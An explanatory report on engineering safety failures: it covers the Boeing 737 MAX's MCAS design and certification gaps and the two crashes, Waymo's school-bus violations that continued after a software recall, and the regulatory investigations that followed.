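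The crew would have seen little sign of the fault in the battery's operation. The radar still searched, the screens still worked, and an empty range gate looked the same as a false alarm. The Department of Defense lists only one other attack on Dhahran during those three days, early on 23 February. It involved two missiles, one on a path that threatened nothing and one that broke up in flight, so it gave the crew little chance to notice the fault.

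The message of 21 February did not give them the information either. It did not define "very long", and the Army had not worked out a figure. The Israeli data showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Because the shift grew in proportion to time, anyone who knew that tracking failed at 50% could have calculated the 20-hour limit. Officials told GAO they had thought the Israeli experience atypical and had presumed no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target. They therefore saw no need for more detailed guidance. The promised software change may also have made waiting seem reasonable.

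The Seattle Times, citing internal Army documents, differs from GAO on whether there was any warning. It reports that technicians sent no alert bulletins because they considered the problem minor, and that memos following up a 20 February list of software improvements did not mention periodic shutdowns. GAO's account came later and drew on interviews with the officials responsible, which makes it more likely that a message went out. Neither account reports that anyone told the crews to restart their computers.

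The Patriot message described a danger but didn't tell crews what to do about it, unlike AECL's letter to Therac-25 clinics, which gave an instruction without explaining the danger. Saǧlam suggests that, without relying on such a message, the computer could restart itself after 15 hours and warn the crew two hours ahead so that they could choose a safer time. After 15 hours the range gate would have shifted by 37.5%, and he notes that engineers would first have to test how well the system tracked with a shift of that size.

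## Boeing 737 MAX: a handling fix extended without a full new safety analysis

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 went into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, one sensor gave a false reading, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

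Boeing first designed the MAX's MCAS to correct the aircraft's handling in tight turns at high speed. When flight tests revealed poor handling near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to correct that too. The extension resembled a patch, although the MAX had not yet entered service. Boeing did not redo the full safety analysis for the extended function, even though the extension had made a false sensor reading in ordinary flight far more dangerous.

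### What MCAS was for

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737, which dates from 1967, sits low to the ground, and the engines on the previous generation, the 737 NG, had only 17 inches of clearance. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines further forward and higher up, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

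With the new position, the MAX tended to pitch up further when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The 737 measures it with two sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, using small vanes that turn with the airflow. In one certification test, a tightening turn at high speed, pilots also felt the control column resist less as they pulled it back, which the rules did not allow.

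MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose with the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser. They move the stabiliser itself to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant pressure on the column. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign authorities, described MCAS's use of the stabiliser as new. The reviewers thought that closer FAA study would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators.

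The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, set out the activation logic in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019. MCAS on the delivered aircraft activated when three conditions held:

- The autopilot was off.
- The flaps, panels that add lift at low speed, were fully retracted.
- The angle of attack, as measured by one sensor, exceeded a threshold that varied with speed.

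The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches.

### Low speeds and a longer movement

In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds to improve the MAX's behaviour near a stall. The force of air on a surface grows roughly with the square of speed, so at half the speed the stabiliser has to move about four times as far for the same effect. The commonly reported limits for a single activation are 0.6 degrees in the original high-speed design and 2.5 degrees after the extension. Data from the crashes fit the larger figure, since MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second and its first activations lasted nine and ten seconds, which gives 2.4 and 2.7 degrees.

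Boeing also had to remove heavy load as a condition for activating MCAS. The load on the aircraft is well above its normal weight in a tight turn, but at low speed MCAS had to work at 1g, the load in ordinary level flight. As a result, a false reading from one sensor was now enough to activate MCAS during a routine climb.

Boeing did reassess part of the risk. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the successive versions of the requirements and found that Revision C covered only high speeds, while Revision D added the low-speed values. Together with the NTSB's account, its findings give this picture:

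| Assessment | What Boeing did after the extension |
|---|---|
| Pilot tests of unintended MCAS activation in a simulator | Repeated them and kept the same hazard class |
| System safety assessment | Did not update it beyond Revision C |
| Analysis of single and multiple failures across the aircraft | Recorded no new analysis beyond Revision C |
| Crew workload after a false angle-of-attack reading | Made no complete assessment that included MCAS |
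| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment for the FAA | Did not add a description of the low-speed function |

Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which carries less strict design requirements than the higher classes, "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The simulator tests did not justify keeping that classification because they reproduced only the stabiliser's movement. They left out the warnings that a false sensor reading would set off at the same time, so the pilots in the tests had an easier problem to diagnose than a real crew would.

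Boeing considered high speed the critical case and concluded that extending MCAS to low speeds required no new assessment. The same stabiliser movement does have less effect on a slow aircraft, but the low-speed version of MCAS moved the stabiliser further. An aircraft that is slow when MCAS activates can also speed up while the stabiliser is still out of position.

### Assumptions about the pilots

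The "major" classification assumed that pilots would react quickly. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed one second to recognise a failure and three to respond. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser would move just over one degree in those four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to manage easily. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the four-second figure, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer even when they expected the event. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". According to the House committee, Boeing never told the FAA about this result.

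Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser m degrees each time and the pilots then move it back r degrees. After n activations, the stabiliser is out of position by:

n × (m − r)

Boeing's conclusion holds only if the pilots correct the whole movement every time, so that r equals m and the error stays at zero. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and they restore only 2, each activation adds half a degree of error. After five activations, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out, the same as after one activation with no correction.

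### An old sensor with a new effect

Boeing also reused parts of the 737 NG's safety assessment, including its assumptions about how crews would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading. The MAX had the same sensors, which were no more likely to fail than before, but a failure was now much more dangerous. A false reading could set off confusing warnings on either aircraft, but on the MAX it could also cause the flight control software to move the horizontal stabilizer.

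The certification process did not expose this because it covered only the changed parts of the aircraft and the parts they affected. The sensors affected MCAS but were not affected by it, so the process did not cover them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that future reviews also cover anything that affects a changed part.

Boeing also missed the danger in its analysis of multiple failures because it considered only the worst case for the angle-of-attack system, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already rated this case catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. A single false reading was less severe before MCAS, but more likely, since it required only one failure. MCAS made it much more severe without changing the rating of the worst case.

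The House committee found that Boeing employees raised concerns in 2015 about MCAS's reliance on one sensor, and in 2016 about false readings and repeated activation. Colleagues dismissed some of these concerns and did not investigate others thoroughly. The chief project engineer who approved MCAS was unaware that it relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly. Boeing's engineers also did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker based on the 767.

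### One false reading, three flights

When a MAX really approached a stall, MCAS worked as a normal control loop. It pushed the nose down, the angle of attack fell, and MCAS returned the stabiliser to its original position. A sensor stuck at a false high value broke the loop, because no movement of the aircraft could bring the reading down. The failure then unfolded as follows:

1. After takeoff, the left sensor reads too high. The captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, starts up. The left-hand speed and altitude displays read lower than the right-hand ones, and alerts report the disagreement.
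2. The pilots retract the flaps while flying by hand, which meets the remaining conditions for MCAS.
3. MCAS pushes the nose down for up to ten seconds.
4. The pilots raise the nose with their electric trim switches and release them.
5. The reading is still high, so five seconds later MCAS pushes the nose down again.

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, when the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. After several activations, the captain noticed the automatic trimming and used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he cut it off again. The crew trimmed with a hand-operated wheel for the rest of the flight. The Indonesian accident report, summarised in KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), found that the crew's defect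 entry was incomplete and that the fault remained uncorrected.

On the next flight, a different crew faced the same sequence. They countered the first two activations and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each one, but their last few corrections were incomplete, and the aircraft crashed.

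On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain corrected only part of the first MCAS activation and all of the second, so some nose-down trim remained. The crew then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them. This stopped MCAS but also disabled their electric trim, and they still had to hold the nose up. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the motor. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the aircraft pitched down.

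### The response after Lion Air

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser (one that moves when it should not). This meant setting the cutout switches and leaving them set for the rest of the flight. Boeing was working on a software update but had not installed it across the fleet when the second aircraft crashed four months later.

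The directive gave crews useful information, and the earlier Lion Air flight had shown the procedure could work. But MCAS still relied on one sensor and could still activate repeatedly, so safety depended even more on pilots reacting as Boeing had assumed. The directive didn't name MCAS, which Boeing had removed from the pilots' manual with FAA approval. The House committee found that Boeing asked for the removal in March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the MCAS redesign.

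The Ethiopian crew cut off the electric trim, as the checklist in the directive required (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019). But the order of the steps mattered, because a crew that did this before fully correcting the trim had to finish correcting it with the hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as speed and the trim error increase. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended more emphasis on correcting the trim first. It found that the training syllabus did not specifically teach how speed affects the force needed to turn the wheel, and that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that force.

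The reviewers cited an earlier procedure that had failed as a safety measure. After a Helios Airways 737 crashed in 2005, the FAA required crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning horn sounded. An FAA inspector was later on board another 737 when the horn sounded, and the crew did not put on their masks. After more such reports, the FAA in 2008 required crews to discuss the warning before the first flight of each day. The reviewers suggested that after a fatal accident, the FAA should consider accepting only 10% to 25% of the risk it normally tolerates until a permanent correction is ready.

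### The alert that did not work

Many MAX aircraft also lacked a working "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which should have appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors' readings differed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and scheduled the fix for a 2020 display update. Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, who led the House investigation, later complained to the Transportation Department's inspector general that Boeing had known of the defect for more than a year and told customers only after the first crash. They also criticised the FAA for taking no enforcement action.

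The angle-of-attack alert would not have stopped MCAS, and it would have added another message to the many the pilots already had to deal with. It might have helped most between the two Lion Air flights. The first captain reported speed and altitude disagreements, which were symptoms of the faulty sensor, but an angle-of-attack message would have pointed technicians towards the sensor itself.

### The redesign

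The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019. Early predictions that a simple software fix would soon return it to service, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) recalled in its preliminary findings, proved badly wrong. The grounding in the United States lasted until November 2020. In its summary of the review, the FAA (2022) listed seven safety issues, which went well beyond the MCAS software. The main changes were these:

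| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | One sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS activates only if both sensors agree |
| Repetition | MCAS could activate again after five seconds | It activates only once in response to a false reading |
| Limit | The stabiliser could overpower the elevators | Pilots can always override MCAS with the control column |
| Disagreement alert | Worked only with the optional gauge | Works on every aircraft |
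| Flight-control computers | One computer could move the stabiliser unchecked | The two computers compare their commands |
| Crews | The manual did not describe MCAS | The manual and simulator training cover it |
| Maintenance | No special check for the grounded fleet | Airlines test the sensors before returning an aircraft to service |

The first three changes, which Boeing described in its response to the Indonesian report, back one another up. Comparing the sensors detects a false reading whether a bird, a wiring fault or a bad repair caused it. If both sensors were wrong in the same way, MCAS could still activate, but only once, and its input would be limited to what the pilots could overcome.

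Boeing added MCAS to correct the MAX's handling, but the plane has to fly without it when the sensors disagree. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no unsafe behaviour with MCAS off in simulated high-speed turns, though its simulator session was limited. The FAA also appointed an independent team of safety and flight-test specialists to evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022).

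The change to the computers came from a separate problem. In June 2019, FAA pilots testing failures in a simulator found that a fault inside a flight-control computer could also drive the stabiliser nose-down. The new MCAS checks could not prevent this, because the fault involved neither MCAS nor a false sensor reading. It created the same hazard, an unwanted stabiliser movement that the crew might not correct in time. Insurance Journal (2020) described the resulting change to the computer as extensive. If Boeing had released its MCAS update within weeks, this fault would probably have remained in the fleet.

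When two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, their readings alone do not show which one is wrong. A US law of December 2022 therefore requires an additional source of angle-of-attack information, calculated from other measurements, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Newly built MAX aircraft must have these changes one year after the FAA certifies a later variant, the 737-10, and aircraft already in service must have them three years after that certification.

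### Who was responsible

Euronews (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators blamed the accident on design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. Boeing responded that its software changes would prevent the flight-control conditions in that accident "from ever happening again". Boeing had a much stronger diagnosis than AECL had after Hamilton, but its claim was narrower, covering only the conditions of one accident.

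US politicians disagreed about the certification process. The House committee's majority staff blamed faulty technical assumptions and a lack of transparency at Boeing, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, the senior Republicans on the committee and its aviation subcommittee also said that the FAA had followed its process, but accepted that the agency and Boeing had to re-examine their assumptions.

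The Transportation Department's inspector general partly supported both sides. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, the office's audit, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS, according to HSToday. The office's earlier report found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, while certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not, according to Courthouse News. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

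The pilots' role is harder to judge. The earlier Lion Air crew landed safely, so the failure was survivable, and complete trim corrections might have saved either of the other flights. But the Lion Air crews were dealing with a function their manual did not mention, and all three crews faced several alarms at once. The NTSB did not analyse the pilots' actions in its recommendations. It concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts. It asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert a failure might produce whenever a safety assessment relies on pilots responding correctly.

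## Waymo and school buses: violations after a completed recall

In November 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, updated the software in about 3,000 cars because some of them had driven past stopped school buses. It filed a safety recall for the defect in December. By mid-January, cars with the updated software had passed at least six more stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the fix had been adequate.

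Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, is extended. Children may be about to cross from behind the bus, so drivers must stay stopped even if the road looks clear. A driverless car can wrongly move past the bus because its software missed the signals, because the software detected them but moved the car anyway, or because a person told it to go.

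### A new prediction method and an older function

Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which manufacturers report a recall. Its automated driving system (ADS) had for some time included functions to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo issued a software release that changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. The failure then developed in these steps:

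1. A school bus stops with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, and the Waymo car stops or slows down for it.
2. The ADS uses the new method to predict what the bus and other nearby road users will do.
3. From these predictions, it calculates that the car may be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It gives clearing the way priority over staying still.
5. The car drives on while the bus's signals are still active.

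Waymo did not say what the new method predicted. The method may have predicted that buses would pull away sooner, in which case a car waiting in front of one would seem to be in the way. Moving aside would then have been right for a city bus trying to leave its stop, but it was illegal and dangerous at a school bus stop.

By Waymo's account this was a regression, since the cars had not behaved this way before the August release. Testing could easily have missed it. Engineers could have found that the new predictions matched road users' actual behavior better than the old ones, and that the cars still made room for buses. The failure appeared only when, at a school bus stop, the software combined the new predictions with the existing behavior of making room for buses. Similarly, the 737 MAX's angle-of-attack sensors had become more dangerous although they had not changed.

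### What the hotfix changed

In Waymo's first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause in October. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release the correction as a hotfix, a patch sent out ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case.

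The hotfix changed which of two goals took priority. Waymo told NHTSA that the ADS would no longer put getting out of another vehicle's way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. In simplified form:

| What the software concludes about the signals | What it concludes about the car's position | Before the hotfix | After the hotfix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Not in the way | Stays | Stays |
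| Active | In the way | Drives on | Stays |
| Not active | In the way or not | May drive on | May drive on |

The new priority has no effect if the software wrongly classifies the bus's lights as off. The same release contained "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, which may have improved recognition, but Waymo did not describe them.

A recall usually starts a repair by telling owners to take their cars to a dealer. Waymo owns its cars and had finished updating all 3,067 of them 23 days before it filed the recall report on 10 December, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. On 24 November Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had a software fix, whether it planned to file a recall for it, and whether it would stop driving when children were boarding and leaving buses. Waymo's safety board decided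 on the recall on 2 December.

A day before that decision, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that was loading students and had been stopped for nearly a minute with its red lights flashing, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The recall report lists 12 citations that Waymo had linked to the defect, the last from 14 November, but does not mention this incident.

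### Incidents in Austin and Atlanta

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Its drivers had not reported the Waymo cars. The district found the violations when it reviewed its footage after an incident in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A city without such cameras could have had just as many violations without knowing it.

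NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the Atlanta incident. The car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to the students getting off, and drove down the other side past the extended stop arm. Nobody was in the car to supervise it. NHTSA opened its first investigation, a preliminary evaluation, on 17 October because of a media report about the incident. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

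NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes two Austin incidents in November, and The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes one on 19 December. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes two more in January. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates one incident to 13 December, but Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* dates it to 12 December, which is more likely because the 13th was a Saturday.

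| Date | City | What the car did | Software in the fleet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Atlanta | Stopped, then drove around the bus | August release | NHTSA |
| 22 September 2025 | Not stated | Slowed to 5 mph, then drove on | August release | NHTSA |
| 12 November 2025 | Austin | Passed a bus as students crossed | Hotfix partly installed | NewsNation |
| 14 November 2025 | Austin | Stopped for a student, then moved off with the student still in the road | Hotfix partly installed | NewsNation |
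| 1 December 2025 | Austin | Passed a bus that was loading students | Hotfix on all cars | Fox Business |
| 11 December 2025 | Austin | Passed an extended stop arm | Hotfix on all cars | FOX 7 Austin |
| 12 or 13 December 2025 | Austin | Passed an extended stop arm | Hotfix on all cars | Particle.news |
| 19 December 2025 | Austin | Slowed but did not stop while an adult and a child crossed | Hotfix on all cars | The Independent |
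| 12 January 2026 | Austin | Stopped, then drove on after a remote assistant's answer | Hotfix on all cars | NTSB |
| 14 January 2026 | Austin | Passed a bus on a special-needs route | Hotfix on all cars | NTSB |

The two entries for 22 September may describe the same event, but neither filing connects them. NHTSA wrote that the Atlanta car had stopped, while Waymo wrote that the car in its first known case had slowed to 5 mph.

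The districts also published totals, which include many incidents not in the table. Austin ISD had recorded 12 violations by the time it wrote to Waymo on 29 October. Its *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November, gives a total of 19, or about 1.5 a week since term began. The incident on 1 December brought the 20th citation, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. In mid-January the district reported 24, which matches the earlier 19 plus the five dated incidents from 1 December to 12 January. The incident on 14 January would make 25 if the district had not already counted it.

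Atlanta's schools knew of six violations by 5 December, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus*. By late January they had recorded nine since May 2025, Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. The schools may have found some of the additional three later in older footage, so the increase doesn't show that all three happened after the fix.

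### Violations that the defect may not explain

Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin ISD alone had counted 19 violations by 14 November, so at least seven of them are not among Waymo's 12, and more if any of the 12 came from Atlanta. Waymo did not list its citations individually, so they cannot be matched with the district's cases.

Some of the other violations may have happened before the August release reached most of the fleet. Austin's count goes back to the start of term on 19 August, the day before the release date, and Atlanta's goes back to May. The defect described in the recall cannot explain any violations by cars still running the older software. But Waymo may also have left out some citations because it had not finished examining them, so the gap between the counts suggests other causes but does not prove them.

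Five of the 19 violations in Austin came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district about its software updates. Waymo didn't finish installing the hotfix until three days after the last of the five, so the cars involved may still have had the old software. The district had understood from Waymo's letter that the updates were already in place, so it understandably, but prematurely, took the five violations as evidence that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

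The six Austin incidents from 1 December onwards are better evidence about the hotfix, since every affected car had it by then. They have at least three possible explanations, and more than one could be true. The hotfix may have missed some cases of the conflict between staying stopped and clearing the way. The cars may have passed buses for a different reason. Or one of the other changes in the November release may have caused a new problem.

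Several details suggest that the cars had trouble recognising a bus's signals, though no investigator has confirmed this. In some of the Austin videos from before the fix, a car drove past a bus's first stop arm, stopped abruptly beside the bus, and then passed the second arm. The defect described in the recall report could explain why such a car started moving again, but not why it had stopped so late, which late recognition of the signals would better explain. Waymo also said, according to NewsNation, that the flashing lights and stop sign had not been visible in the Atlanta incident, when its car was leaving a driveway that the bus was blocking.

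Waymo's work with the district in December fits the same explanation. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which would help improve recognition. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars committed another two or three violations after the test.

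### The remote assistant's answer

Investigators have published a detailed sequence of events for only one incident after the fix, which occurred on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 am, a school bus travelling west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The street had two through lanes in each direction, with a turning lane between them. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

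An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent a prompt to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from elsewhere: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, and the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash.

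The November hotfix would not have prevented this. It instructed the ADS to stay stopped for a bus with active signals even if the car was in another vehicle's way. Here the car had stopped, then moved after a person told it that the signals were not active. Nothing in the NTSB account suggests that the older function for priority vehicles played a part. The Waymo car was in the inner lane for oncoming traffic, separated from the bus by two other lanes, so it was not blocking the bus. This explanation combines the recall report with the NTSB's account because Waymo has not published the logic that led the car to move.

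The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". The assistant might have had a poor view of the bus, misunderstood the prompt or simply made a mistake. Each cause would require a different correction, and none involves the priority rule that Waymo changed in November.

When a car refers an uncertain case to a person, a wrong answer can also cause a failure. A stricter design could keep the car stopped whenever its sensors detect a school bus that may be loading, unless two people independently confirm that the signals are off. This would hold up traffic behind some parked buses, but it would protect against one person's wrong answer, provided the other did not make the same mistake.

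Before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria the ADS or an assistant used to decide that a car could proceed despite a stopped bus. The questions were in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, which also defined the behaviour under investigation more broadly than Waymo defined the defect in its recall report a week later. The request covered any car that passed a bus while the bus was preparing to load, loading or finishing, or at any other time when its stop arm was out, not only cars that stopped and then moved off too early.

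In its letter of 20 November, Austin ISD had demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. This would have prevented violations during those hours, whether the fault was in the software or in remote assistance. The 1987 pause in routine Therac-25 treatment had worked in the same way. But the district's proposal would have stopped the service for more than eight hours each school day, and Waymo refused. It told NewsNation that it believed its updates had meaningfully improved performance.

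### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

After the November update, Waymo said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, made a similar claim in January, adding that the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that none of the incidents had involved a collision.

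Human drivers set a low standard. Blad cites a survey-based estimate from state school transport officials that drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. In the 12 January incident, the other five vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, and investigators describe only the Waymo car as having stopped and checked. In Austin, Waymo had received 24 of more than 7,000 citations by mid-January, or about 0.3%.

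That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often Waymo's cars met stopped buses. Their violation rate was about average if they accounted for 0.3% of all encounters between cars and stopped buses in Austin, about a tenth of the average if they accounted for 3%, and about ten times the average if they accounted for only 0.03%. Peña's "thousands" of encounters a week covered the whole country, so they don't show how many took place in Austin. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each car has encountered a stopped school bus, which would allow a proper comparison if Waymo supplied the figures.

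Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo had received 24. This comparison is unfair to Waymo as a measure of how well each car drives, because Waymo runs many cars and the others are individual vehicle owners. It is more relevant to whether a correction works. A person who is fined can change only their own driving, but Waymo can correct its whole fleet with one update, so it is reasonable to expect repeat violations to fall sharply after a successful fix.

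Waymo also pointed to its overall injury record, telling CBS News that its cars had five times fewer injury-related crashes than human drivers and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. If those figures are right, they are a reason not to take the cars off the road altogether, because some passengers would switch to more dangerous human-driven cars. They are weaker evidence of safety around school buses, because encounters with school buses are a small part of the cars' driving and an injury record doesn't capture errors that have not yet hurt anyone.

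In the recall report, Waymo also said that the sensors for detecting pedestrians and avoiding collisions kept working while its cars drove past the buses. That reduces the danger, but a crash in Santa Monica, California, shows why it is not enough. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV on the way to school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The car may well have done better than a person, but it could not stop in time. A child stepping out from behind a school bus could present the same problem, which a car avoids by staying stopped.

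### The recall query

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026 and closed its earlier preliminary evaluation. It wrote that most of the incidents identified in that evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the hotfix. NHTSA opened the query to assess whether the remedy was adequate and to find out what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

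The published counts do not explain why most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix. If NHTSA included all 19 of the Austin violations up to 14 November, it must know of at least 20 incidents after the fix. Only six of these have public dates, and Atlanta's revised total could add at most three more. The agency may have records of many incidents that the districts have not publicised, or it may have counted fewer of the early ones. The opening document lists eight citations from Austin, but the manufacturer's count and the overall total are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on a small blog. Some of the withheld incidents probably come from Waymo's own monitoring, because NHTSA had asked for field reports as well as citations.

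Violations may have become less frequent after the fix even though most of them came after it, because the two periods differ in length. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the hotfix, while the period after it lasted almost a year. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 21 in the 50 weeks after, most would have come after it, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 80%. The counts would also depend on how many cars were running and how carefully people looked for violations. But Waymo had described the hotfix as a remedy for the defect, and the large number of later incidents gives NHTSA good reason to ask what it missed.

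Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. If correct, this is encouraging because the period includes parts of two school years. However, it also includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on someone recording and reporting the violation. Waymo's first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation. The statement also doesn't cover mid-January to March, so Waymo may have received citations then, well after the hotfix was complete.

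The November hotfix may not be the reason the violations stopped in March, if they did stop. Waymo could have changed the software again or changed how its remote assistants work. NHTSA's query is harder to answer because the agency is assessing a 2025 remedy in cars that may have received many updates since. Waymo said it would answer the agency's questions and supported further discussion of how recalls should work for self-driving software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*.

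Neither federal investigation has established why the cars kept passing buses after the fix. The NTSB opened its investigation (HWY26FH007) in January 2026 and intends to issue safety recommendations, but had published no probable cause by early September. NHTSA's query was still open on 2 December 2026 and could lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall. To decide whether one is needed, NHTSA will have to separate any incidents in which the priority conflict persisted after the hotfix from those caused by poor recognition, a remote assistant's wrong answer or something else.

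## Waymo and closed freeway lanes: a second recall for a similar failure

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because some had driven into freeway construction zones, and it updated their software by the end of the month. In October and November its cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 11 more times. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, 13 days after NHTSA opened its query into the school bus fix.

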